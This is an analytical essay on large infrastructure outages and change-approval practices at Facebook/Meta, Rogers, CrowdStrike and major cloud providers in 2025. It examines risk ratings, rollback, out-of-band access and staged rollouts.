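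Other stories about the buildings are less certain. ZDNet's *Facebook's giant outage* relayed a New York Times report that engineers couldn't enter the buildings with the affected servers because their access cards had stopped working. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021) mentioned a claim that someone needed an angle grinder to get to a router. APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021) described reports of staff locked out of Facebook's offices as "fanciful". Facebook's own account doesn't mention the cards or a grinder.

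After the backbone was working again, engineers still had to restore the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. If everything had restarted at once, the sudden demand could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed the caches, which hold copies of frequently used data, and caused more crashes.

Facebook had run "storm" drills in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook credits these drills with helping its engineers manage the returning load after the outage without another widespread failure. But it had never simulated losing the entire backbone, so in the drills engineers could still use the rest of the company's infrastructure to respond.

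### Repair that depends on what is broken

A circular dependency exists when two or more systems each need another in the group to work. At Facebook, engineers needed their tools to repair the backbone, many of the tools needed DNS, and the DNS servers needed the backbone. This caused no problems while all three were running. Once the backbone failed, engineers couldn't restart any of them in the usual way.

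Engineers at other companies have found similar loops. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* describes disaster tests at Google in which losing the servers that check people's identities locked staff out of their workstations. In another case, the system that alerted engineers lost the server that held its settings, so nobody could redirect the alerts to another office. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, found circular dependencies in its core platform and started a programme to break them. During a 2022 outage, staff at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost the network they needed to make repairs.

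Repair took up most of this outage, as it had at Amazon in 2017, but at Facebook the command that broke the network also slowed the repair. An estimate of rollback time based on normal conditions would therefore have been far too low.

Someone at Facebook could have recognised the mistake within a minute and ordered a reversal, but nobody could have done it remotely. Approving changes and watching the results therefore offers limited protection when a change can cut off its own repair. Before approving a network change, a reviewer has to ask whether the team could still roll it back if it disconnected everything it touched.

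### A second way in

Out-of-band access lets engineers reach and repair equipment without relying on the network under repair. In *Re: Facebook post-mortems*, a message to other network operators, Nussbacher (2021) describes a typical arrangement as a local broadband line or wireless modem attached to the router. An engineer can then connect even if the company's own network is down.

Facebook had out-of-band access, but wrote only that it "was down". Sinn, in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, takes this to mean that the access was already out of service before the command ran. He also suggests that the out-of-band system probably ran inside the data centres, so losing the backbone would have made it hard or impossible to use. Facebook's wording fits either explanation.

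A separate network costs money and needs maintenance. Sinn writes that companies often build theirs from old equipment and monitor it less closely than the main one, so engineers may discover that it has failed only when they need it. Most routers have a single port for this purpose, so one broken link can cut off access. In a large company, the backup network also needs complicated routing and can become as difficult to run as the main network. One operator quoted by Nussbacher guessed that a dedicated connection to every rack of servers would be too expensive.

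Sinn recommends treating the backup network as seriously as the main one, testing it regularly, and blocking any change to a device that lacks a working second connection. Such a block is an automated form of change approval. It would have stopped Facebook's command if the backup was already down, but not if the command itself disabled the backup, because both connections would still have been working when they were tested just beforehand. Engineers also have to know what the second connection depends on. APNIC recommends separate equipment, routes and domain names for the systems that control a service.

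Easier emergency access could also help attackers. Janardhan acknowledged that Facebook's precautions against intruders had slowed the recovery, but thought better everyday security was worth the delay. He gave no figures, and they would be hard to produce, because Facebook can measure a delay of several hours but can't count the break-ins its precautions prevented.

Some of the delay may be avoidable without weakening security. Cloudflare's staff lost several minutes in 2019 partly because they had rarely practised their emergency login, and more practice would not have made it easier for an outsider to use. Companies can also keep strict checks on who may use an emergency tool, provided the checks still work during an outage. Some of Meta's checks did not, and Meta (2022) reports that authorisation checks had made emergency tools dependent on the servers behind its website. The company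 has since developed secure access controls for these tools that work with each team's existing permissions.

### Changes that undo themselves

Some routers can undo a change even when engineers can't reach them. Sinn describes a feature from the manufacturer Juniper called "commit confirmed", which applies an engineer's new settings and starts a timer. If the engineer doesn't confirm the change before time runs out, the router restores the old settings. An engineer who has accidentally cut the connection can't confirm the change, so the router reverses it.

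An approved change ordinarily stays in place until someone removes it. With "commit confirmed", the router restores its old settings when a timer runs out, unless someone confirms the change after having a chance to see its effects. This kind of approval limits how long a fault lasts. If the timer is set to ten minutes and a change makes the router unreachable as soon as it takes effect, the router will restore its old settings ten minutes later, even if no one has found the cause.

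The timer helps only if the damage appears before someone confirms the change. According to Sinn, Facebook's failure came after a short delay, because updates take time to spread through a backbone. An engineer, or a program acting for one, might have confirmed the change while everything still looked normal. A longer timer catches more of these delayed faults but leaves each fault in place for longer. Sinn concludes that adding timeouts gives only the illusion of a solution. That seems too harsh for changes that cut off access immediately, which the timer was meant for.

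Automatic reversal has other limits. Many devices don't offer it, and large companies that change thousands of routers with their own software have to build support for it into that software. Facebook may not have treated its command as a change to settings, because the command was meant to assess capacity. The old settings also have to be safe to restore. Knight made its losses worse by putting back an earlier version of its software, and Google in 2019 had to rebuild configuration data that its control programs had lost. Finally, a device has to be running to reverse a change. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in July 2024, many of them couldn't reverse it, and people had to repair those by hand.

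### Testing recovery with everything switched off

In 2022 Meta described BellJar, a system for finding out what a program needs to recover. BellJar gives engineers a few virtual machines cut off from almost everything beyond the basic operating system, including DNS and Meta's internal network services. The team responsible for a program lists the outside systems it believes the program needs, and BellJar makes only those available. BellJar then follows the team's written recovery instructions. If the program doesn't start, either the instructions or the list is wrong.

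Teams can run this test before each new release. Meta can also combine the teams' lists to look for loops that no single team would notice, such as one in which the first program needs the second, the second needs the third, and the third needs the first.

A reviewer could easily miss the changes that create such loops. At Meta, a routine upgrade of the Python programming language once made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Meta's programs also share code libraries that change too quickly for any one team to read every line. BellJar can detect a new dependency on a service even if nobody knew the service existed.

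Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe an incident that began when Meta released a faulty update to a scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs across a group of machines. The scheduler began stopping programs that should have kept running, including a database it needed, so the scheduler broke too. Engineers normally relied on the scheduler to install the previous version, but they couldn't do this while it was broken.

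Meta releases all such changes in stages, so the faulty update had reached only one data centre, which limited the number of users affected. Engineers sent users' traffic to data centres that still worked, which Facebook had lacked in 2021, and most people noticed only a short interruption. The team then used BellJar's emergency tools to start a copy of the scheduler by hand with the faulty code disabled. Once it was running, they could reverse the update in the normal way.

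Meta later put the database under a different scheduler. It also required the team to run regular recovery drills, because engineers needed the emergency tools so rarely that they might struggle to use them under stress.

The company has also made its larger drills harsher. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting power to an entire region without first moving work elsewhere. Engineers began with regions not yet in use, then tried small working ones and finally large ones. They found that the shutdown signal also stopped the programs coordinating the shutdown, which left other programs running with nothing to manage them. Meta now lets the coordinating programs ignore shutdown signals caused by a loss of power.

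These drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and they take down one region at a time. Meta is still preparing to run them on regions that are serving users. Deliberately disconnecting the whole backbone would reproduce the 2021 failure more closely, but it could cause the same outage again.

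## Rogers in 2022 and a formally approved network change

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its mobile, internet and home phone services nationwide for about a day, after its engineers deleted a filter from some of its routers. The deletion was part of a planned upgrade and had gone through a formal process, which rated each change for risk and based the level of scrutiny on that rating. Rogers had rated the start of the upgrade "High", but the rating had fallen to "Low" by the time its engineers came to delete the filter.

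The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC. Xona relied mainly on Rogers' written answers and meetings with Rogers staff. The published version has many redactions. When the CRTC asked Rogers which parts were confidential, the company claimed confidentiality even for its entire reply. *Telecom*, a CRTC staff letter, called this claim "highly unusual".

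### The filter

Rogers carried mobile and fixed-line traffic over the same core network. Its distribution routers connected this core to the networks that served customers. These routers received routes to the rest of the internet through BGP, the protocol involved in Facebook's outage, and used a second protocol, OSPF, to share routes inside Rogers' network.

The distribution routers' standard configuration allowed internet routes to pass from BGP into OSPF, and the filter held most of them back. The upgrade changed how these routers shared the addresses of some DNS servers. Staff deleted the filter, which dealt with the old addresses, to clean up the configuration. The routers then passed every internet route into OSPF.

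Engineers made the change in three distribution routers at 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, and the core began to fail two minutes later, according to Rogers' account in IT World Canada. By 4:58 all the core routers had received more routes than their memory could hold. Rogers had not limited how many routes they would accept, although such limits are a standard precaution against this well-known kind of mistake.

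Rogers told Canada's Competition Tribunal that a "coding error" had deleted the filter, but according to Xona, staff deleted it on purpose because Rogers had decided that the upgrade required it. If a second technician had checked that the engineers carried out the plan correctly, as the SEC wanted at Knight, the technician would have found nothing wrong.

### Emergency calls and card payments

The outage affected 10.24 million mobile and 2.92 million fixed-line customers, according to an updated Rogers filing reported by IT World Canada. It lasted 26 hours by Xona's dates, although many customers regained service sooner. Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, relied on Rogers, so debit payments failed across the country. Hospitals, governments, utilities and transport services also lost connections.

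Many Rogers customers could not call 911. A phone that loses its own network can normally make an emergency call through another company's, but Rogers' radio masts were still working, so phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core network was briefly up, and some newer phones switched networks by themselves. Removing the SIM card could have helped other customers reach a different network, but Rogers did not tell them this.

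Rogers took nearly four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 networks. It also could not deliver public emergency alerts to its mobile customers, including one issued that morning for Langham, Saskatchewan.

### From High to Low

Rogers had divided the upgrade into seven phases and started the first on 8 February, according to MobileSyrup. An algorithm rated the risk of each change, based partly on how earlier changes had gone. It rated the first phase High and later ones Medium. After five phases without an incident, it rated the sixth Low.

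The Low rating meant that staff did not have to give the change extra scrutiny, seek approval from more senior people or test it in a laboratory. Xona found that this went against normal industry practice, which is to treat such a change to a core network's routing as high-risk and test it first. Rogers' process also included an audit of the settings being changed, but the audit did not flag the deletion.

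Xona's published report does not identify who gave the final approval or what that person could see. In its *Commission Letter addressed to Ted Woodhead*, the CRTC asked Rogers why it had removed the filter and what it had expected to happen. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether the approver misunderstood the change or simply trusted the rating. Change boards' approval rates don't help either, because they leave out changes rated too low to go before the board.

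Organisations still need some way to decide which changes to examine closely. If senior engineers had to examine every small change, they would have little time for the dangerous ones, and Xona supported keeping a rating system. But a wrong rating can remove several checks at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous change normally faces three independent checks, each of which catches half of all faults, so one fault in eight gets through. If the algorithm wrongly rates one dangerous change in ten as Low, and those changes skip all three checks, the share of faults that get through rises from 12.5% to about 21%, and nearly half of those come from changes that nobody examined.

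### Why five successes proved little

Five successes would have been weak evidence even if all the phases had been identical. If each had a 13% chance of causing an outage, all five would still succeed about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%, Rogers would have needed about 300 successes in a row.

The phases also differed from one another. The core failed within minutes of engineers deleting the filter, so no earlier phase can have made the same change under the same conditions. The earlier successes showed that Rogers' staff could carry out other parts of the upgrade, but they provided almost no information about what would happen when large numbers of internet routes entered the core.

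Each of the seven phases of the work made a different change, so the earlier phases did not test the sixth, although the division may have looked like a staged rollout. Changing a single distribution router first might not have contained the damage, because OSPF passes each router's routes on to the others.

Past success also doesn't show how much damage a failure would do. The first and sixth phases both involved a core that carried nearly all of Rogers' services. Even if the algorithm had correctly rated a failure as less likely, the worst case was as bad as before.

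Lowering a risk rating after repeated success makes more sense when the changes are alike. A company that has installed the same software on 50 similar routers has some evidence of how the 51st installation will go. Rogers' algorithm lowered the rating after successes regardless of how different the next change was, and Xona criticised it for not accounting for the danger of changing the rules for sharing routes.

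### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers found the cause about 14 hours after the outage began. The times below come from Xona's report and Rogers' account of the first failure.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m. | Engineers begin deleting the filter |
| 4:45 a.m. | The core starts to fail |
| 5:30 a.m. | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 6:00 a.m. | Rogers' technology chief warns his counterparts at Bell and Telus of a possible cyberattack |
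| About 6:50 a.m. | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 8:39 a.m. | Rogers notifies the 911 network companies |
| 8:54 a.m. | Rogers posts its first message to customers |
| About 7 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 7:00 a.m., 9 July | The outage ends |

As at Facebook nine months earlier, the engineers needed the failed network to reach its equipment remotely. Rogers' management network for its routers ran over the failed core, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company, so technicians had to travel to the routers.

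Most of the staff also used Rogers for their phones and home internet, which made it hard even to assemble a team. Under a 2015 agreement between Rogers, Bell and Telus, some employees could switch to a competitor's SIM card in an emergency, but Rogers had too few of them. It sent more to its remote sites about five hours into the outage.

At first, the engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night, and Rogers never confirmed to Xona how many. The team suspected two of these changes and focused on the core routers, which had crashed, but the flood was coming from the distribution routers. As at Fastly, the engineers had to find the right change before they could reverse it.

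Rogers had not set its routers to automatically undo changes that nobody confirmed, as "commit confirmed" does. Xona was unsure whether this would have helped with the distribution routers.

Once engineers knew the cause, the recovery went fairly smoothly. They limited how many phones could reconnect at a time, because millions of simultaneous attempts could have overloaded the mobile network again. Rogers had learned to do this from a mobile outage in April 2021.

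### The remedies by 2026

Rogers put overload limits on its core and distribution routers. Xona expected these limits to prevent the same failure as long as they stayed in place. Rogers also built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and gave every member of its incident teams a competitor's SIM card. It introduced automatic rollback on the core routers, though Xona described the use of rollback across the network as partial. *Telecom* (2024), a July letter from the CRTC, said that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the measures, including Xona's additional recommendations.

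A new algorithm would have rated the deletion High and sent it to senior technical staff for a stricter audit and approval. Laboratory testing can now lower a change's rating, which is a better basis than the success of earlier phases because the change itself is tested. The value of such a test still depends on how closely the laboratory resembles the live network, and Xona could not assess how thorough Rogers' tests were. Xona also considered the algorithm so complex that only real use would show how well it worked.

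The largest project was to give mobile and fixed-line services separate cores, so that a failure in one would leave the other working. Rogers (2022) estimated the cost at C$261 million, and MobileSyrup reported that the work would take up to two years, but it took longer. In *Telecom*, a December 2025 letter from the CRTC's staff, Baggley (2025) noted that Rogers' work on its core would continue in 2026 and asked for another progress report by 10 July; Rogers replied that day. The summary in the CRTC's *General Information* repeats that the company has carried out Xona's recommendations, but does not say that the separation is finished.

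Separate cores limit how much of the network a failure can take down, whatever its cause, provided engineers don't make the same faulty change to both cores at once. They also cost more and give staff two networks to manage. Xona did not regard the shared core as a design flaw, because many large operators use a shared core.

Three days after the outage began, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, demanded that the big telecoms companies agree to help one another in emergencies, according to Cartt.ca. Twelve companies signed an agreement that September. It covers sharing staff and equipment, telling the public about outages, and emergency roaming, which lets one company's customers use another's network. Rogers then made roaming agreements with Bell, Telus and several smaller operators.

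The agreement is not binding, and a company can refuse roaming customers if its network lacks capacity. Nobody knows whether the other companies could have taken on more than 10 million Rogers customers in 2022. Xona also wanted companies to test what happens when the masts work but the core does not, because phones need the right signals before they will look for another network. This situation had blocked 911 calls during the Rogers outage.

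Binding rules have come more slowly. In September 2025 the CRTC required operators to notify it of major outages and report on them. The following month, several companies asked it to review and change the decision, according to the CRTC's *Telecom* (2025). The CRTC also began work on a policy to make networks more resilient, and its *Telecom* (2026) shows that it was still consulting on this in July 2026. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026), an industry group, argued that networks differ too much for one technical standard and that rules should be flexible and based on results.

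### Would a stricter approver have caught it?

Xona concluded that the new rating would have led to a stricter audit and approval, but did not claim that the approver would certainly have refused the change. A knowledgeable reviewer had a good chance of catching the mistake, because the deletion was visible in the change, unlike the bug at Fastly, and network engineers already knew that such a mistake could flood a core network. Xona thought routing experts from the equipment manufacturers would have been especially useful in auditing the change.

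To see the danger, a reviewer had to know what the distribution routers would do without the filter and that the core routers had no limit. A more senior approver without that knowledge might also have approved the change. The two kinds of router came from different manufacturers and had different settings and default behaviour, so an expert in one could miss a problem in the other.

A stricter approver could have prevented the outage without understanding the fault, by insisting on a realistic laboratory test. If the laboratory had copied the live routers and supplied a full set of internet routes, the test core would probably have failed within minutes.

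Xona wrote that diligently following the improved change process would be the most effective way to avoid a similar outage. That is reasonable for the many faults that a route limit can't stop, but for this one the limit is the stronger protection, for the same reason as Amazon's capacity minimum. Rogers had also applied earlier improvements unevenly. It improved its change process and strengthened its mobile network after the April 2021 outage, but did not fully extend those improvements to the core that failed 15 months later.

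## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems stopped working. CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program at length and released them in stages, but it sent new data for the program to every customer at once, after an automated check. This exempted a whole category of changes from the usual precautions, while at Rogers a single change had skipped the usual checks because it was rated low risk.

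CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, explains the fault. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at the company, answered questions about the release before a congressional subcommittee that September. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) contains his testimony and the company's later written answers.

### A security program in the kernel

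CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects computers by running a program called a sensor on each one. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. From there it can detect when other programs start and when they write or delete files, and can block them. It also loads early during startup, so it can detect malicious software that runs before ordinary programs.

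Meyers told Congress that the kernel also helps the sensor protect itself, because attackers who break into a computer often try to switch off its security software. He said one group, Scattered Spider, regularly gained access to the kernel to do this.

A fault in the kernel does much more damage than one elsewhere. If an ordinary program tries to read from an invalid part of memory, Windows can close it and keep running, but if a kernel program does the same, Windows stops the whole computer and shows the "blue screen of death" error.

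### Separate rules for code and data

CrowdStrike could change what a sensor did by sending new code or new data. New code went through extensive tests, including Microsoft's certification programme for Windows hardware and drivers. CrowdStrike then ran it on its own computers before offering it to customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The data, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, consisted mainly of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. The company released new content 10 to 12 times a day to keep up with attackers. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it to all customers in one session. Customers could keep their most important computers a version behind on code, but they could not delay content this way. Cloudflare had treated its firewall rules similarly before its 2019 outage.

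Meyers explained that CrowdStrike had not treated content as code because it was "strictly configuration information". The file was configuration information, but that is a poor guide to its risk, because the content determined what a program in the kernel would do.

### Twenty inputs for 21 fields

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a feature to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a way for Windows programs to pass data to one another. The feature used a template. An engineer enters a pattern in each of the template's fields, and the sensor compares each pattern with one piece of information about what is happening on the computer.

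A file of definitions gave the template 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 pieces of information. The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months, because all the content that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) dates the first such release to 5 March and three more to between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked.

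On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The company's analysis of a typical crash shows what happened next:

1. Windows notified the sensor that a program had created a named pipe.
2. The sensor made a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one piece of information.
3. To check the new pattern, it looked for a 21st address and read whatever value came just after the end of the list.
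4. The code checked that this value was not zero, which would have meant that the address was missing. The value was not zero, so the sensor continued.
5. The sensor tried to read from that address, which did not lead to valid memory, and Windows crashed.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. A bounds check usually prevents it by comparing the requested position with the length of the list before reading. The sensor had no such check at this point. As at Fastly, a setting that followed the published rules triggered a hidden defect in software released earlier.

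### Why every check passed

CrowdStrike and Microsoft had tested the sensor and its content in several ways, none of which exposed the mismatch.

| Check | Why it did not find the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The software did not compare the number of fields with the number of inputs |
| 12 automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the template | The test content matched any possible value |
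| Microsoft's certification | It used the content available at the time, months before the faulty file existed |
| Four releases in March and April | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator in July | It relied on the definitions, which gave the template 21 fields |

Several of these checks had the same gap, so together they gave less protection than independent checks would have. If three checks each catch half of all faults, one fault in eight gets past them when they are independent, but one in two does when they all miss the same half. The test cases, the stress test and the early releases never used a specific pattern in the 21st field, so running more of them would not have helped. The validator did examine the new pattern, but it used definitions that did not match the sensor's code.

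CrowdStrike had not run the new content on a working sensor. It had tested the template's first content this way, then relied on the validator for later releases. A single Windows computer with an affected version of the sensor would have crashed the next time it received a relevant notification, probably soon after getting the new content.

### Who approved the file

Representative Mark Green asked Meyers whether AI or an individual had decided to launch the update. Meyers replied that AI was not responsible and that the release was part of a standard process. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the file had failed its test and gone out by accident. Meyers said that it "tested as clean or good and that's why it was allowed to roll out".

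The validator's result therefore served as the approval. CrowdStrike did not tell the House Committee on Homeland Security whether an employee also had to confirm the release, or what that person would have seen. Green asked in writing for specifics on how much the company relied on "AI or automation" rather than manual decisions in its updates. CrowdStrike's entire answer, "The July 19 incident was not caused by AI," did not address how much of the process was automated.

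The denial is plausible. Falcon uses AI models to detect threats, but CrowdStrike describes Rapid Response Content as separate from those models, and a mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs is an ordinary programming error.

People had made the important decisions earlier. CrowdStrike's staff designed the template, selected the test data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field. The company also decided that content did not need a staged rollout. Engineers entered new patterns through a screen based on the faulty definitions, so using the 21st field would have looked normal. CrowdStrike's account doesn't describe a typing slip, although one member of Congress called the incident a "fat finger". Meyers said that staff had followed the process.

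CrowdStrike could have required a person to approve every file. At half an hour each, 12 files a day would take six hours, far less than reviewing Meta's 100,000 daily changes would take. But a second reviewer who looked at the July file would have seen an acceptable pattern in a field listed in the definitions. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to compare those definitions with the sensor's code or insist on trying the file on a real computer.

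The validator also had a good record. Meyers said it had been in use for more than a decade, with 10 to 12 updates a day, which comes to about 40,000 updates. He knew of no earlier case of this problem. One such failure in 40,000 is a low rate, though a single event can't establish it precisely. Yet 8.5 million crashed computers still averages more than 200 per update. A very reliable approver can't make up for releasing an update to everyone at once if the rare failure is large enough.

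### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike is usually said to have withdrawn the file 78 minutes after releasing it, although neither the root cause analysis nor the testimony gives the release and withdrawal times. During that period, the file could reach any Windows computer that was online and running an affected version of the sensor. CrowdStrike's analysis does not show how quickly the crashes accumulated, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many computers would have been spared if the company had withdrawn the file after ten minutes.

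Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more computers but did not remove it from those that had already crashed. The sensor loaded early each time one of these computers restarted, so it could read the same file and crash Windows again before the computer could receive a correction. At first, someone had to delete the file by hand on each affected machine and then restart the machine.

CrowdStrike then developed a USB drive that removed the file automatically. On 22 July it introduced automated repairs, and Meyers said that most of the recovery happened after that. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that about 97% of affected devices were thought to be working again by 24 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. This was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies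 by about 1% from week to week.

CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of computers separately, whereas Facebook's engineers had to restore one network before everything that depended on it could return. If each of the 8.5 million computers had needed ten minutes of a technician's time, the work would have taken about 1.4 million hours. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi pointed out that rural organisations might have had to wait days for someone qualified to arrive.

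### Estimates of the damage

On 20 July, the day after the faulty update, Microsoft published its estimate that 8.5 million computers had been affected. The best-known estimate of the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurance company Parametrix. Representative Eric Swalwell cited it at the hearing, along with the company's estimate that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

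Delta Air Lines had the worst disruption of any US airline. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), it cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500. Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million. Gizmodo breaks this down as $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. These are Delta's own figures, and the airline is trying to recover the money in court.

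CrowdStrike's recorded expenses were about 3% of Parametrix's estimate. *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in its March 2026 annual report, lists about $178 million over two financial years after subtracting expected insurance payments. The 3% figure leaves out lost sales and the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep customers, but most of the damage clearly fell on organisations that had no part in the decision to release the file.

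### Repairs to the fault and to the process

CrowdStrike first fixed the mismatch by changing the sensor to supply all 21 inputs. It also restricted the 21st field to wildcards so that older sensors would not crash. The tool that builds the sensor now checks that the number of inputs matches the definitions, and CrowdStrike used the tool to confirm that no other template had the same problem.

CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check on 25 July. The check prevents the crash whenever the content refers to an input that isn't there, whatever caused the mistake. The company also began testing every field with specific patterns and each new piece of content before release. Two outside security companies were reviewing the code and the release process.

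The most important change was to release content in stages. CrowdStrike now tries new content internally, then sends it to customers who have volunteered some of their computers as early adopters, and then makes it generally available. It monitors the results between stages and can withdraw the content if something goes wrong. Under this process, the July file would probably have crashed CrowdStrike's own computers and gone no further.

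Customers can also delay or refuse updates. Meyers recommended that test computers get updates early, and acknowledged that computers that wait longer will lack the latest information about threats. He said CrowdStrike could not override a customer's choice, even if a threat was serious. Cloudflare, by contrast, kept a way to send rules against active attacks worldwide immediately.

Customer control over updates is another form of change approval, though most customers can't judge a file's contents. They benefit mainly because they can wait to see what happens to those who install it first. This works only if the early group includes enough different kinds of computers to expose a fault.

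Customers in the first group to receive a bad file could still face the same slow repair. When Ezell asked how CrowdStrike would avoid another difficult recovery, Meyers described the staged rollout and the new customer controls. Swalwell recalled that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. He said it then released updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and developed a way to automatically restore a computer to a working state. CrowdStrike's 2024 list of remedies did not include this kind of automatic recovery.

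### Moving security software out of the kernel

The outage renewed interest in keeping security products out of the Windows kernel. Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer updates and ways to provide more security functions outside the kernel. Swalwell understood that Microsoft had agreed to make more of these functions available, but Meyers could not say when.

Swalwell suggested that Apple's restrictions on access to its operating system's kernel might have prevented a similar outage on Macs. Meyers replied that programs can crash outside the kernel too, but agreed that such a crash affects only the application, while a kernel crash can stop the whole computer.

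If CrowdStrike's sensor had crashed outside the kernel, the computers would have lost some protection, but most would probably have kept running and could have downloaded a corrected file. The outage might then have lasted closer to the 78 minutes that CrowdStrike took to withdraw the faulty one.

CrowdStrike said it already used functions outside the kernel where Windows supported them, but that "significant work" remained before a security product could do without a kernel driver. Meyers said kernel access was the most effective way to detect attacks and prevent tampering on Windows as it then stood. CrowdStrike has an interest in keeping its access, but an attacker who controls the kernel can disable defences that run outside it. Microsoft would therefore have to provide reliable protection against this before security companies could safely give up their own drivers.

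### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Part of the case concerns whether the airline had approved the update. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta complained that CrowdStrike had installed it "without its knowledge or consent". According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replied that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update the airline's systems.

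Both descriptions could be accurate. A customer who subscribes to a constantly updated service can agree to receive updates in general without knowing about any particular one. This is similar to the standing approval many organisations give for routine changes, except that the customer's own staff don't carry out the work. Delta's general agreement showed CrowdStrike that it wanted current protection, but did not provide a check on the July file.

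On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of computer trespass and gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake. Reports differ on the fraud claim. TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* says part of it survived, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw it out. The ruling did not decide who was right, because Georgia courts dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim could succeed.

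Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. This is a counterfactual, like the SEC's claim about a double-check at Knight. Delta's claim has stronger support, from CrowdStrike's own analysis, because an affected computer would have crashed whether or not anyone understood why, while the double-check depended on a technician noticing the error.

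Delta and CrowdStrike also disagree about the size of any award. Michael Carlinsky, a lawyer for CrowdStrike, said the worst outcome would be a payment in the "single-digit millions". The company argues that the contract governs the dispute and that Georgia law generally prevents Delta from using negligence claims to recover purely financial losses.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally and received no reply. Other airlines recovered faster, which suggests that Delta's preparations or systems may have prolonged the disruption, but the faulty file caused the initial crashes.

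In March 2026, Delta and CrowdStrike were still exchanging evidence. By June, CrowdStrike had also sued Delta, and both claims were pending, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The US Department of Transportation had closed its investigation of how Delta treated passengers, after finding that they had received prompt refunds and adequate assistance.

CrowdStrike has had more success against other claimants. A federal court dismissed a lawsuit by CrowdStrike shareholders in January 2026, and they did not appeal. Another court dismissed a case by airline passengers in June 2025, but their appeal was still pending when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026.

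## The cloud outages of 2025

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare together had five large outages between June and December 2025. In four of them, a person or an established process had allowed a step that was harmless in itself, such as a change to a database permission. Other software then turned it into something harmful and spread the result across the network. To foresee the harm, anyone approving the step would have had to predict what several programs would do with it. The remaining outage, at Amazon, began when two automated processes interfered with each other, and no person approved the action that caused the damage.

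### Blank fields at Google

Google's cloud services rely on a program called Service Control, which checks, among other things, that customers stay within their usage quotas. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks and released it one region at a time. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout, according to Google's report, as quoted by Willison (2025). The rollout therefore reached every region without the faulty code running.

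At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with some fields accidentally left blank entered the database that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region the new code looked for a value that wasn't there and crashed. It then restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

In its first statement, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google blamed "an invalid automated quota update". This suggests that a program made the change and nobody examined it individually. Google's release process had let the code through two weeks earlier because its rollout had gone well.

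Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to a copy of Google's report published by one of its customers, Ventrata. They had an off-switch ready for the faulty checks after about 25 minutes. Most regions recovered within two hours, but in us-central1 the quota database became overloaded and recovery took much longer. Pingoru lists the incident as lasting seven hours and 27 minutes.

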